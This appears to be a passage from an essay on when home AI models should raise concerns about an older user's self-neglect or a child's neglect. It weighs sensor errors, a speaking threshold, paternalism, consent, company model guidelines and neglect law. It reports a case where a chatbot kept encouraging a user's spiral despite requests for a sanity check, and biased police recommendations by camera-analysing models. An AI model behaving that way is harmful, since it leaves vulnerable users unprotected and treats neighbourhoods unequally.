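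Errors about whether anyone is present matter more for detecting decline. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* said that Gemini had mistaken dogs for deer and reported a person in an empty room. Android Authority collected similar complaints, including one about a Home Brief that described someone in a house that had been empty all day. One user's indoor cameras mistook passing headlights for a person moving in the room. If the software reported a person in Ruth's kitchen on a day when she had not got out of bed, it would hide the change that an assistant should notice.

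These were early reviews, and none gives an error rate. Google has since worked on false alerts. Its November 2026 update improved Activity Zones on its newest wired cameras, according to *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026). But fewer needless alerts would not necessarily make the descriptions more accurate.

A model can also describe a scene correctly and give poor advice about it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 clips from Amazon's Ring home cameras. They showed each model still frames and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had labelled 39% of the clips as showing a theft or break-in. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, GPT-4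 almost never did, and Claude did so 12% of the time. Yet on clips that showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, not counting its many refusals. Gemini's rate was 38.5% and Claude's was 43.0%.

The two answers do not necessarily conflict. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a burglary could reasonably say that no crime seems to be happening and still call the police. It is more troubling that Claude's advice depended so little on whether there was a crime. By Jain and colleagues' counts, Claude recommended the police for about 47% of the clips that showed a crime and 43% of those that did not. In the worked example, a flag is eight times as likely for someone in decline as for someone who is well. Claude was only 1.1 times as likely to recommend the police when there was a crime, so its recommendation is almost no evidence of one.

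GPT-4 also gave a different type of answer from Gemini on 30% of clips, and from Claude on 77%. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even after allowing for the activity shown, the time of day and other factors. The prompts never mentioned the location. Gemini also used phrases such as "casing the property" more often in its answers about neighbourhoods with fewer white residents. Jain and colleagues had not expected these differences, and a check for bias by skin colour alone would have missed them.

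All three models are several generations old, so the percentages show how models behaved in 2024. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists the inconsistency among known failures, but it repeats the original GPT-4 example and does not test newer models. A similar bias in judgements about neglect could make an assistant give more weight to worn furniture in Daniel's living room than to whether his children have eaten. Checking this would require testing current models on scenes of meals and untidy rooms.

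### The speaking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person really is in decline. Let *B* be the net benefit of a response when the decline is real, compared with staying silent, and *C* the cost of the same response when the person is well. The expected value of responding is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and silence counts as zero. Responding is therefore better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

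*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The fraction on the right is the *speaking threshold*, the probability of real decline above which a given response does more good than harm. The general idea is older than AI assistants. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out principles for software that takes the initiative. Such software, according to *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), must balance the value of acting against the disruption caused by interrupting.

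Suppose that every response does 10 units of good if Ruth really is declining. If she is well, a private question might do 1 unit of harm, a message to her niece 10 and a report to social services 90. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the harms. They are higher for responses that are harder to undo.

| Response | Cost if Ruth is well | Threshold | One flag (30%) | Two linked flags (36%) | Two independent flags (77%) |
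|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her privately | 1 | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell her trusted contact | 10 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Report to an authority | 90 | 90% | No | No | No |

Before any flag, the probability is 5%, below even the lowest threshold, so on these figures the assistant should not question users at random. A single flag is enough to justify a private question.

Ruth has shown two signs that a device could detect, less cooking and missed medication, and both have lasted for months. A holiday or a flat battery is therefore an unlikely explanation, but her doctor may have stopped the tablets and she may be eating at a friend's house. The probability that her self-care is declining could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 77%. Throughout that range, the assistant would be justified in asking Ruth a question but not in making a report. Whether it should tell her niece depends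 on a figure it does not have.

The case for asking also depends on an unwanted question doing little harm. If the harm of an unwanted remark about her health were scored as 5 instead of 1, the threshold for asking would rise to 33%, and a single flag would no longer be enough. An assistant that phrases the question badly, or asks it in front of her neighbour, therefore needs stronger evidence than one that asks tactfully and in private.

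### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares each response only with silence. If asking Ruth and telling her niece were equally helpful, asking would always be better, since it does less harm when the assistant is wrong. Telling the niece can be better only if it achieves something that asking cannot, perhaps because Ruth is too confused to answer. If telling the niece had a benefit of 20 and asking Ruth had a benefit of 10, telling the niece would be the better choice when the assistant was more than about 47% sure.

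The benefit of speaking up also depends on the danger. If Ruth's heating failed in January and she did not respond, a message to her niece might be worth 100, and the threshold for sending it would drop from 50% to 9%. A single threshold for every kind of warning sign would make the assistant either too slow in an emergency or too quick to comment on minor signs, such as toast for dinner.

The assistant can also wait. If meals have been dwindling for months, waiting another week adds little risk and may show whether the pattern is temporary. Sudden confusion or an unheated home leaves no time to wait. A sensible rule would depend on both how likely it is that something is wrong and how fast the situation could get worse.

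Silence may also do harm by falsely reassuring the user. Fritz and colleagues told participants that a lack of alerts did not mean they were healthy, but one woman with recent symptoms still took it as a sign that she was well. A user who knows that an assistant raises problems may draw the same conclusion from its silence. The formula ignores this harm because it gives silence a value of zero.

False alarms also accumulate. If a detector checks each user once a week and wrongly flags 10% of those who are well, a healthy user can expect about five false flags a year and, if each week is independent, has a less than 1% chance of getting none. The second needless question probably does more harm than the first, because the user has begun to expect the assistant to be wrong. One participant in Fritz and colleagues' study ignored alerts after deciding the system had misread their movements. Participants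 answered fewer than 2% of the emailed alerts and 8% of the follow-up texts. Many preferred a phone call, so distrust cannot explain all of the missing replies.

Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, propose "interruption budgets". For a home assistant, this could mean a cap on how often it raises a concern, so that it speaks only when the evidence is strongest. They also want systems to distinguish low-risk suggestions from interventions that commit the user to more. Having a separate threshold for each response serves this purpose.

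Finally, asking Ruth produces evidence, because she knows whether her doctor stopped the tablets and where she has been eating. The probability of decline may fall sharply if she has an explanation, but it rises if she says she has been too tired to cook since July. "I'm fine" changes it little, because people in trouble say that too. The chance of learning something useful can justify asking even when the probability is slightly below the 9% threshold, and it is a good reason to ask Ruth before telling anyone else.

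After a restless-night alert, the health workers in Fritz and colleagues' study asked when the person had gone to bed, how often they had got up, and whether pain, worry or a trip to the toilet was the cause. Serban (2026) describes a planned test of automated conversations, linked to alerts from home sensors, with households affected by dementia. Recruitment began in late August 2026 and there are no results yet.

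### Tests of when to speak

Most recent tests of proactive assistants concern the next few seconds rather than a change over several months. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) introduces ProVoice-Bench, a set of tests for voice assistants. In some tasks, the assistant must stay silent until it hears something the user specified in advance, such as an alarm. Having the user specify the trigger removes much of the need for judgement. If Ruth had asked in the spring to be told whenever she missed three doses in a week, her assistant would now only have to count the missed doses.

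When the user has not chosen a trigger, there may be no single right moment to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* collects participants' judgments about when an AI should have contributed to their unscripted group conversations. It allows for several acceptable moments and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a real difference in preference. An assistant that learned its timing from the average user would therefore speak at the wrong time for some people.

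In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) found a weakness in the tests for assistants that watch a video feed and guide people through tasks such as cooking. Every five seconds, the assistant must decide whether the current step is complete and whether the person has made a mistake. On one benchmark, a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while no published model had scored above 0.27. The timer was useless for confirming that a step was finished, but its score showed that a system could score well on mistake detection just by speaking at a typical moment.

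Even a small error rate also produced many errors when a model checked often. Qwen3.8-Max, a large AI model, raised a false alarm in 53% of the steps that contained no mistake. Chen trained a much smaller model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Equal time had passed in both moments, but only one contained the evidence that justified speaking. This training cut the model's false alarms from 18% of checks to 7%.

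These results come from people following recipes in a kitchen, and may not apply to a person who has stopped using the kitchen. But tests of home assistants could include the same kind of comparison. An assistant that monitors a home all year should do better than one that doesn't use its sensors and asks every user once a month how they are eating.

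## Whether voicing concern is paternalistic

Even if the assistant were certain that Ruth had stopped taking her tablets, she could reply that this was none of its business. The speaking threshold gives that objection little weight, and only when she turns out to be well. But if commenting unasked wrongs Ruth, it may do so even when the assistant is right and the remark helps her.

*Paternalism* means interfering with a person, or putting one's own judgement in place of theirs, for their own good and without their consent. A critic of talkative assistants could use the idea to argue for silence:

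1. What Ruth does about her meals and tablets affects only Ruth.
2. She is competent to decide about them.
3. Unasked comment on such matters treats her as less than competent.
4. Treating a competent adult that way wrongs her, so the assistant should stay silent.

The last step needs more support, because a small wrong might be worth committing to prevent a stroke. A critic who wants complete silence must also hold that a benefit to Ruth rarely or never excuses wronging her.

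### Conduct that affects only the user

This argument relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill expected readers to object that nobody lives in isolation and that people who ruin themselves usually hurt someone close to them. He answered that conduct stops being private when it breaks a definite obligation to a particular person. On this view, a man whose drinking leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing them, not for drinking.

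The argument for silence therefore does not cover Daniel's evenings. Ruth has no comparable obligation. Her niece may worry, and other people may have to pay for her care if she has a stroke, but so many choices cause worry or expense that almost none would be private if those effects counted. A habit such as leaving a pan on a lit hob in a block of flats could endanger her neighbours, but missing tablets and skipping suppers does not, so the first premise holds for her.

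The premise helps the critic less than it seems to, because the harm principle limits only compulsion. Mill wrote that a person's own good is still a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". He later added that others may offer someone advice, and even "obtrude" it on him, as long as that person remains the final judge. He also thought that the manners of his day made people too reluctant to point out one another's faults. By Mill's standard, the assistant could bring up the tablets without being asked, but it could not refuse to play the radio until Ruth had taken them.

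Mill's support has a limit, because he counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" as a form of compulsion, alongside legal penalties. A single remark is hardly coercion, but repeating it every morning could start to have a coercive effect.

### Competent people can lack a fact

Mill argues that a passer-by may forcibly stop a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of falling, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

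The man on the bank may be competent and still need the warning, because he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Ruth may understand exactly what her tablets do but not know that she has missed four doses this week. Her ability to decide whether to take them doesn't show that she chose to skip those doses.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this point in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* permits interference only where a dangerous choice may be uninformed or involuntary, including brief interference to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also overrides choices that are informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted only the soft version, and he doubted that it was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that are not truly their own. Forgetfulness, depression or a misread label could make Ruth's missed doses involuntary in Feinberg's sense, and asking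 her is about the mildest way to find out whether they are.

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein names Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, who defend hard paternalism by pointing to how often people make mistakes. Sunstein is better known for defending *nudges*, which steer people without forbidding anything, and argues that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. All four writers could accept the assistant asking Ruth about her tablets. They would disagree about what it should do once she had replied that she knew the risks and had stopped taking the tablets on purpose. A soft paternalist would then have no further grounds for interfering.

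A home assistant cannot establish whether Ruth has decision-making capacity, so it should presume that she does. This presumption doesn't give the assistant a reason to avoid asking her the question, though it is a reason to accept her answer.

### How giving reasons can be disrespectful

Whether voicing concern can be paternalistic depends on the definition. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism as interference with someone's liberty of action, justified only by that person's own welfare, interests or values. A remark about tablets leaves Ruth free to do everything she could do before. Dworkin later proposed a wider definition, in which one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only in the belief that it will benefit them. An unprompted remark clearly meets the last two conditions, so the dispute is over whether it interferes with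 Ruth's autonomy.

Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism, published in 2000, centres on judgement instead of liberty. She argues that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, in a matter that properly belongs to that person, because they regard their own as better. By this test, voicing concern is not paternalistic on the main point, because Ruth still decides about her tablets. But the assistant does decide one small matter for her, that she will think about the tablets over breakfast.

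George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust of their agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are theirs to manage. Suppose a man has a job offer and his mother sends him the employer's accounts before he has had a chance to look for them. The accounts are accurate and he can still take the job, but he is hurt that she assumed he would not have checked.

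*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that giving reasons can wrong someone but argues instead that unwelcome persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. The two accounts can differ on the same remark. If Ruth has told the assistant never to discuss her health, even a tactful and respectful reminder would be wrong on the 2017 account. If she welcomes reminders, they are not wrong on that account, even if the people who designed them had a low opinion of old people's memories. The 2017 account is also easier to apply, because a company can ask users what they want but may struggle to find out whether its own product conveys distrust.

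A third way to judge a remark is by which part of a person's reasoning it affects. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, divides rational agency into the powers of recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, which are roughly the abilities to see what is worth pursuing, to choose among such things, and to carry out the choice. Reminding Ruth that Tuesday's dose is still in the box helps her carry out a plan she already has. If the assistant tells her that she ought to value a longer life over fewer dizzy spells, it challenges the choice itself, which is much more her own affair.

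None of this supports the critic's general claim that unasked-for comments treat people as less than competent. A passenger who tells a driver that a tail-light is out has noticed something the driver could not see, and does not doubt the driver's ability to drive. An assistant that mentions four unanswered reminders is in much the same position. But if it adds that Ruth no longer seems to be coping, it is judging her, and Tsai's objection applies.

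### When silence fails someone

Silence can also be paternalistic, and Shiffrin's definition explicitly covers omissions. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, about 90% said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Most meant to spare the patient distress, and they made that choice on the patient's behalf. If a company programmed its assistant to keep quiet about missed doses because the news might upset older people, the company would be deciding for Ruth what she could bear to hear.

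Other replies to the critic hold that reasoning with someone treats them as a rational agent. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), distinguished reasoning with a person from treating them as someone to manage or cure. An assistant that noticed Ruth's missed suppers and quietly began adding soup to her shopping list would be managing her. If it told her what it had noticed, she could disagree. Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026) describes persuasion as an essential way of recognising someone's rational agency. Galley is writing about moral questions, and whether to take a tablet is mostly not one, but the reasoning carries over fairly well because giving Ruth a reason assumes that she can respond to it.

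Relational accounts of autonomy question the critic's picture of the independent adult. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On these accounts, people learn to govern their own lives through relationships, and keep the ability partly because others support it. In a 2009 article, Andrea Westlund argued that autonomous people hold themselves answerable for their commitments when others ask about them. On this view, asking Ruth why she has stopped cooking invites her to use her autonomy. If nobody asks, she may lose the habit of explaining her choices, even to herself.

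Relational accounts give reasons against frequent comment as well as complete silence. Carolyn McLeod, writing about medical care in 2002, argued that people need to trust their own judgement to act autonomously, and that how others treat them can damage that trust. An assistant that questioned Ruth every few days could make her doubt a memory that was working well.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a much worse failure to speak, a widely reported case in which a user drifted from a speculative late-night chat with an AI model into an all-consuming story. The user's eating and sleep deteriorated over several days while the model kept up its encouragement, even when asked for a sanity check. A friend who saw the same thing and said nothing about food or sleep could hardly claim to be respecting the user's autonomy. But this user was talking to the model constantly, whereas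 Ruth's assistant would have to bring up a subject she had not raised.

### What changes when the speaker is a device

The philosophers above had human speakers in mind. A friend who mentions the tablets goes home afterwards, and Ruth can change the subject or stop inviting her. The assistant stays in the kitchen, the bedroom and the hall, and Ruth can get away from it only by unplugging equipment she uses for other things. This makes the intrusion Tsai describes harder to escape and brings repeated remarks closer to the pressure that worried Mill.

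When an assistant voices concern, it also reveals that it has been monitoring the user. London, Razin and colleagues, in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (2023), draw on earlier research to warn that proactive systems can weaken users' sense of agency. The loss of control can also feel alienating, especially to someone who suspects surveillance. But people may forget about equipment that never draws attention to itself, which undermines their consent. Ruth might forget about the hall camera for months, then learn from the kitchen speaker how rarely she had been going out. An assistant that voices concern should be ready to explain where it got the information.

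The device's memory makes its remarks more exact than a friend's. "You seem tired" is an impression that Ruth can dispute. "You have missed fourteen doses since the first of October" sounds like an audit, but she can also check the record and correct it, perhaps because she took the tablets without replying to the reminder. Exact memory is most objectionable when it is selective. An assistant that recorded every missed dose but did not record Ruth's request to drop the subject would be worse than a forgetful friend.

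Another question is whether Ruth's medication is the assistant's business. Philosophers who write about blame often say that a critic needs *standing*, a role or relationship that makes the matter their concern. Ruth's doctor and her niece both have it. A speaker she bought to listen to the radio does not, at least at first, but a tool can acquire something like standing over a narrow subject. Few people take offence at a seat-belt alarm, partly because buyers expect a car to have one. Ruth manages her own devices, so by setting medication reminders she has made her medication part of the assistant's job, but she has never done the same for her post.

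Tsai's account is also hard to apply to a home assistant, because it depends on the speaker's motive and the assistant may have no attitude to Ruth at all. Any distrust would belong to the people who decided when it should speak. A rule that applied to every user with a medication reminder would be about as insulting as a smoke alarm, while one that took effect on a user's seventieth birthday would be much more so. But a company that sets even a uniform rule for when millions of assistants should comment on their owners' habits is making something close to public policy, and Ruth can't argue with the company as she could with a friend.

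The company may also profit from what the assistant says. Mill generally defended the freedom to give advice, but he found the question harder when the adviser "derives a personal benefit from his advice". He was thinking of pimps and gambling houses, which are far less respectable than a grocery business. Still, Amazon sells food, so if its assistant offered ready meals to someone who had stopped cooking, the offer would be both practical help and a sales pitch.

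Commercial pressure can also encourage silence. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward smooth, agreeable interactions, while companies rarely measure whether their users' lives improve. If an assistant annoys Ruth, she might stop using it. She would struggle to tell whether its remarks or its silence served her interests or the maker's.

London and colleagues argue that a system with access to the most private parts of someone's life should act as a *fiduciary*, with a duty to put that person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. A summary of their work, AI-CARING's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Issues for Developing Future AI Assistants*, recommends that designers support the user's goals instead of those of a relative or of a company with products to market. This would mean that an assistant should not offer to sell Ruth food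 when it first mentions her missed meals.

### Consent given in advance

Consent removes most of these objections. Suppose that in the spring Ruth had said, "Tell me if I stop taking my tablets." If the assistant then spoke up in December, it would be carrying out her judgement. The remark would not be paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's definition, which requires a lack of consent, and it would not go against her will. She could also have chosen between a spoken message and a note on the screen.

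Anderson and colleagues propose a general version of this arrangement for AI models that give personal advice. Providers would offer at least one optional mode designed for the user's long-term wellbeing. The user would choose whether the model acts as a *concierge* that carries out requests, a *collaborator* that thinks a problem through with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. The model would have to briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Ruth, for example, might want a coach for her tablets and a concierge for everything else.

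Optional modes suit people who plan ahead, which those who most need help may not do. London and colleagues observe that a forgetful user has to anticipate future needs, make a plan and configure the device, all of which require the abilities that are failing. Relatives can help, but some users have none nearby and others would resent it. It therefore makes sense for the maker to ask every user during set-up, before anything has gone wrong, whether they want the assistant to voice concern. Once decline has begun, the question is no longer neutral. If the assistant asks Ruth whether she would like to hear about missed tablets in a week when she has missed four, it has more or less told her that she missed some.

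A harder case arises when someone tries to bind their future self. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Ruth might similarly tell the assistant, "Keep telling me about the tablets, even if I tell you to stop." If she then tells it to stop in December, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from her.

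Philosophers have debated a more serious form of this conflict in dementia. Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin discussed above) argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a competent person's instructions should keep their authority after that person loses capacity, because they express what the person thought made their life worth living. Rebecca Dresser replied that carers also owe something to the person in front of them, whose interests may have changed and who may be content. Either view might lead carers to follow Ruth's spring request if her later objection came from a confusion she had feared. If she had changed her mind while competent, neither view would give it priority, because a competent person can withdraw her own instructions. Mill thought there were limits even for competent people, and rejected contracts of voluntary slavery because people cannot use their freedom to give it up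 altogether.

An assistant usually cannot tell a change of mind from confusion, but a reminder matters much less than medical treatment or slavery. When Ruth objects, the assistant could tell her once about the spring request and ask whether she wants to cancel it. If she says yes, the assistant should stop, since she is the one who has to listen to the reminders. This rule would sometimes stop a reminder that a confused user needed. Ruth could reduce that risk by choosing in advance that a cancellation takes effect only if she repeats it the next day, since a repeated objection is better evidence of a settled wish.

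Her request to be told about missed tablets would not cover telling her niece, whom she would have to choose separately as a trusted contact. An assistant also should not treat a guess about what she would have wanted as a request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Guesses of that kind come up in the documents AI companies write to guide their models' behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around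 Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and respecting social and professional norms.

In new Model Spec text reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Shiffrin objects to paternalism on very similar grounds. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, OpenAI says the model can raise this and help the user reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

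OpenAI also emphasized autonomy before this revision. Its *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and made as many rules as possible easy to override to avoid paternalism. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* also cited human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions instead of deciding for themselves what would be good for society.

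Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It recognises a user's right to make decisions within their own life. If a user asks for a software fix that Claude thinks is mistaken, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do what the user wants. The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". For example, when a user mentions that they will lose their job unless some code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to bring it up.

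Askell and colleagues say Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. Ruth presumably wants her treatment to work, too. They also warn against training Claude to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, because this could make it care more about covering itself than about the person. A home assistant that advised seeing a doctor after every missed meal would have the same fault.

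Under both companies' guidance, an assistant would often behave similarly, mentioning what it has noticed and letting the user decide. The reasons differ somewhat, since Anthropic asks Claude to weigh wellbeing as part of being helpful, whereas the OpenAI passage relies more on helping users reconsider. Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules and the constitution as a description of good character, and regrets that OpenAI has cut back its earlier language about kindness and love for humanity. Neither document guarantees how a model will act. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

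These passages are harder to apply to an assistant that monitors a kitchen. In the examples about emails and code, someone brings the model a request, which shows what they want and gives the model an occasion to speak. Ruth hasn't asked for anything, so the model has no instructions to follow about the missed tablets, and staying silent isn't obviously more faithful to her intentions than asking about them.

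OpenAI has added guidance to its Model Spec on using past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. What people do at home is ambiguous evidence of both. If Ruth leaves her pillbox untouched because she no longer wants the tablets, a respectful assistant would leave her alone. If she keeps forgetting them, it would tell her. An assistant instructed only to respect her preferences would not know which to assume. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on such cases.

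Social norms are not much help yet either. A visiting nurse may ask whether someone has taken their tablets, a dinner guest probably shouldn't, and nobody expects a radio to. Home assistants that can sense what people do and talk to them about it are too new for people to have agreed on which of these they resemble.

It may also be unclear whose wishes count. Anthropic distinguishes the *operator*, a business that builds a product on Claude, from the user, and asks Claude to respect the operator's reasonable product decisions. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave a developer's instructions priority over a user's when the two conflicted. A speaker company could therefore try to make an assistant more talkative or more discreet than Ruth would like. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also consider the interests of third parties in a conversation, but a visitor who walks past a hall camera is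 not in a conversation. Both companies leave much to the model's judgement, so whoever builds a home assistant still has to decide how often it may speak, about what, and on how much evidence.

### Ruth's answer

The case for asking Ruth once is strong because she set the reminders, the assistant has a record that she may not have, and a private question leaves every decision to her. Her reply should then determine what the assistant does.

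If she says she hadn't realised, she was like the man at the bridge, and the assistant can offer to change the reminders. If she says the tablets make her dizzy and she has decided to stop, the assistant may still help by telling her that some blood-pressure medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, and that a pharmacist could tell her whether hers is one of them. Once she knows this, her choice is better informed, and raising the subject every week would only be an attempt to wear her down. A real change, such as a fall or a new prescription, would be a reason to raise it again.

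She might also say, "Mind your own business." The assistant should then stop commenting on the tablets, since she does not owe it a reason. It need not treat this as a refusal of all comments, because few people who say this about their medicine would want it to keep quiet about a gas leak. If Ruth makes it clear that she wants no comments at all on how she lives, the assistant should comply unless there is immediate danger.

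None of these replies would justify messaging Ruth's niece. This would take away Ruth's control over who knows about her health, without her consent and for her own good, so it would meet all three of Gerald Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. Mill's bridge example could justify it only in an emergency, if Ruth were too confused to understand a warning or there were no time to give one.

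## When the person neglected is a child or a dependent adult

Daniel could also tell his assistant to mind its own business, but if its concern is about supper, he would be deciding for two small children as well as himself.

### What counts as neglect of a dependent

American federal law defines child abuse and neglect as, at minimum, any recent act or failure to act by a parent or caretaker that results in death, serious physical or emotional harm, or sexual abuse or exploitation, or that presents "an imminent risk of serious harm" (quoted in the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2022*). States must include at least this conduct in their own laws to qualify for certain federal funding, according to the National Academies, but their wording differs. Texas recently narrowed its definition of neglect to require "blatant disregard" for the consequences as well as actual harm or immediate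 danger, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), an analysis of the federal figures by the American policy blog Child Welfare Monitor.

In England, by contrast, *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026*, the statutory guidance the Department for Education issued in March, defines neglect as the "persistent failure" to meet a child's basic physical or psychological needs in a way likely to seriously impair the child's health or development. Its examples include inadequate food, inadequate supervision and abandonment. One missed supper isn't neglect under this definition because it isn't persistent. Leaving a toddler alone for an evening, even once, could meet the American definition because the risk is immediate.

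The federal rules on adult protective services, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define neglect as a caregiver's or fiduciary's failure to provide goods or services that the adult needs for health or safety. A fiduciary here is someone responsible for another person's affairs, so a son who manages his mother's money from another city could neglect her by leaving the heating bill unpaid. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it might also cover a devoted husband who is so tired that he sleeps through his wife's evening medicine.

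### Poverty, bad weeks and exhausted carers

Poverty is the hardest of these to separate from neglect, partly because the law mixes the two. Every American state's definition of maltreatment includes at least one factor related to income, according to Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024). English criminal law has a more useful test. Under the Children and Young Persons Act 1933, as quoted in Bury Safeguarding Partnership's *Neglect Strategy*, a parent who cannot provide food, clothing, medical aid or lodging is neglectful if they fail to take steps to get it. By this test, a father who has no food at home and goes to a food bank is not neglecting his children.

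However, a parent may have reasons not to ask for help. LPE Project's *The Maternal Control Complex* quotes a Rhode Island mother in extreme poverty who was afraid to ask "because I'm scared that it's gonna work against me". So an assistant that has never heard Daniel ring a food bank can't conclude that he doesn't care.

How long a problem lasts helps distinguish neglect from a bad week. Safeguarding Network, a British training body, warns that neglect often has no single obvious sign and advises professionals to keep a chronology of their concerns. A home assistant is well suited to keeping one. If Daniel has flu, supper may be toast for four nights, but proper meals should return when he recovers.

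An assistant can judge an unfamiliar style of parenting better by the child's needs than by local custom. Children who eat dinner at nine, share a bed or make their own sandwiches may be well fed and rested. An AI model could easily mistake unfamiliar habits for harmful ones, and a bias like the one in the Ring tests would add to an existing racial imbalance in child protection investigations. According to the advocacy group Children's Rights, more than half of Black children in the United States experience an investigation before they turn 18, compared with roughly a quarter of White children.

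An exhausted carer may leave the same needs unmet as an indifferent one, but rest and practical help are much more likely to solve the problem for the exhausted carer. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* expects professionals to distinguish hardship and acute family stress from parental abuse and neglect. An assistant often won't be able to make that distinction, but it doesn't have to before speaking to the carer, because a hungry child needs supper whether the father is broke, ill or drunk. The cause matters more for deciding what help the assistant should offer and whether anyone else should be told about possible neglect.

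### Why the case for silence weakens

Ruth bears most of the consequences when she misses her tablets, but Daniel decides whether there is supper, and the children go without when there is none. The objection from paternalism mostly does not apply when an assistant brings up supper for the children's sake rather than Daniel's. Mill also excluded children from his principle of liberty, because they still need other people to look after them.

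A four-year-old cannot move out or buy food, and a baby cannot explain what is wrong, while an adult who dislikes how a household runs can usually leave or complain. *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* asks professionals to interpret babies' non-verbal cues and to remain curious when relying on a parent's account.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities to people because they are vulnerable to what we do. On this view, Daniel has the strongest responsibility because his children depend on him most, but other people have some responsibility if the children's welfare also depends on their actions. If only a company's product had detected months of missed suppers, the company could not easily claim that the children were none of its concern.

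Taken alone, this argument could justify monitoring every nursery. But parents need room to bring up children in their own way, and children usually benefit from that. Under English guidance, a child's welfare is paramount, but children are best looked after within their families unless compulsory intervention is necessary. Children also have their own interest in the family's privacy, and they are the ones officials question or examine after a mistaken report. Their dependence is a strong reason to speak to Daniel, but it can count either for or against telling anyone else.

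Unlike a child, a dependent adult may be fully capable of deciding whether anyone should interfere. A man who relies on his wife for meals because he can't get out of bed without help might still prefer late meals at home to punctual ones in a care home. The assistant should ask him and give his answer the same weight as Ruth's.

### Speaking to the carer and telling someone else

If children are going hungry, somebody should act, but it does not follow that the assistant should report it. The person best placed to feed them is usually in the same home.

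An assistant should speak to a carer only if it has reasonable evidence that a dependent is missing something they need, and no sign that raising it would put the dependent in danger. It doesn't need to prove neglect. Unless the matter is urgent, it should also wait until any children are out of earshot, because hearing a machine question their parent could frighten them.

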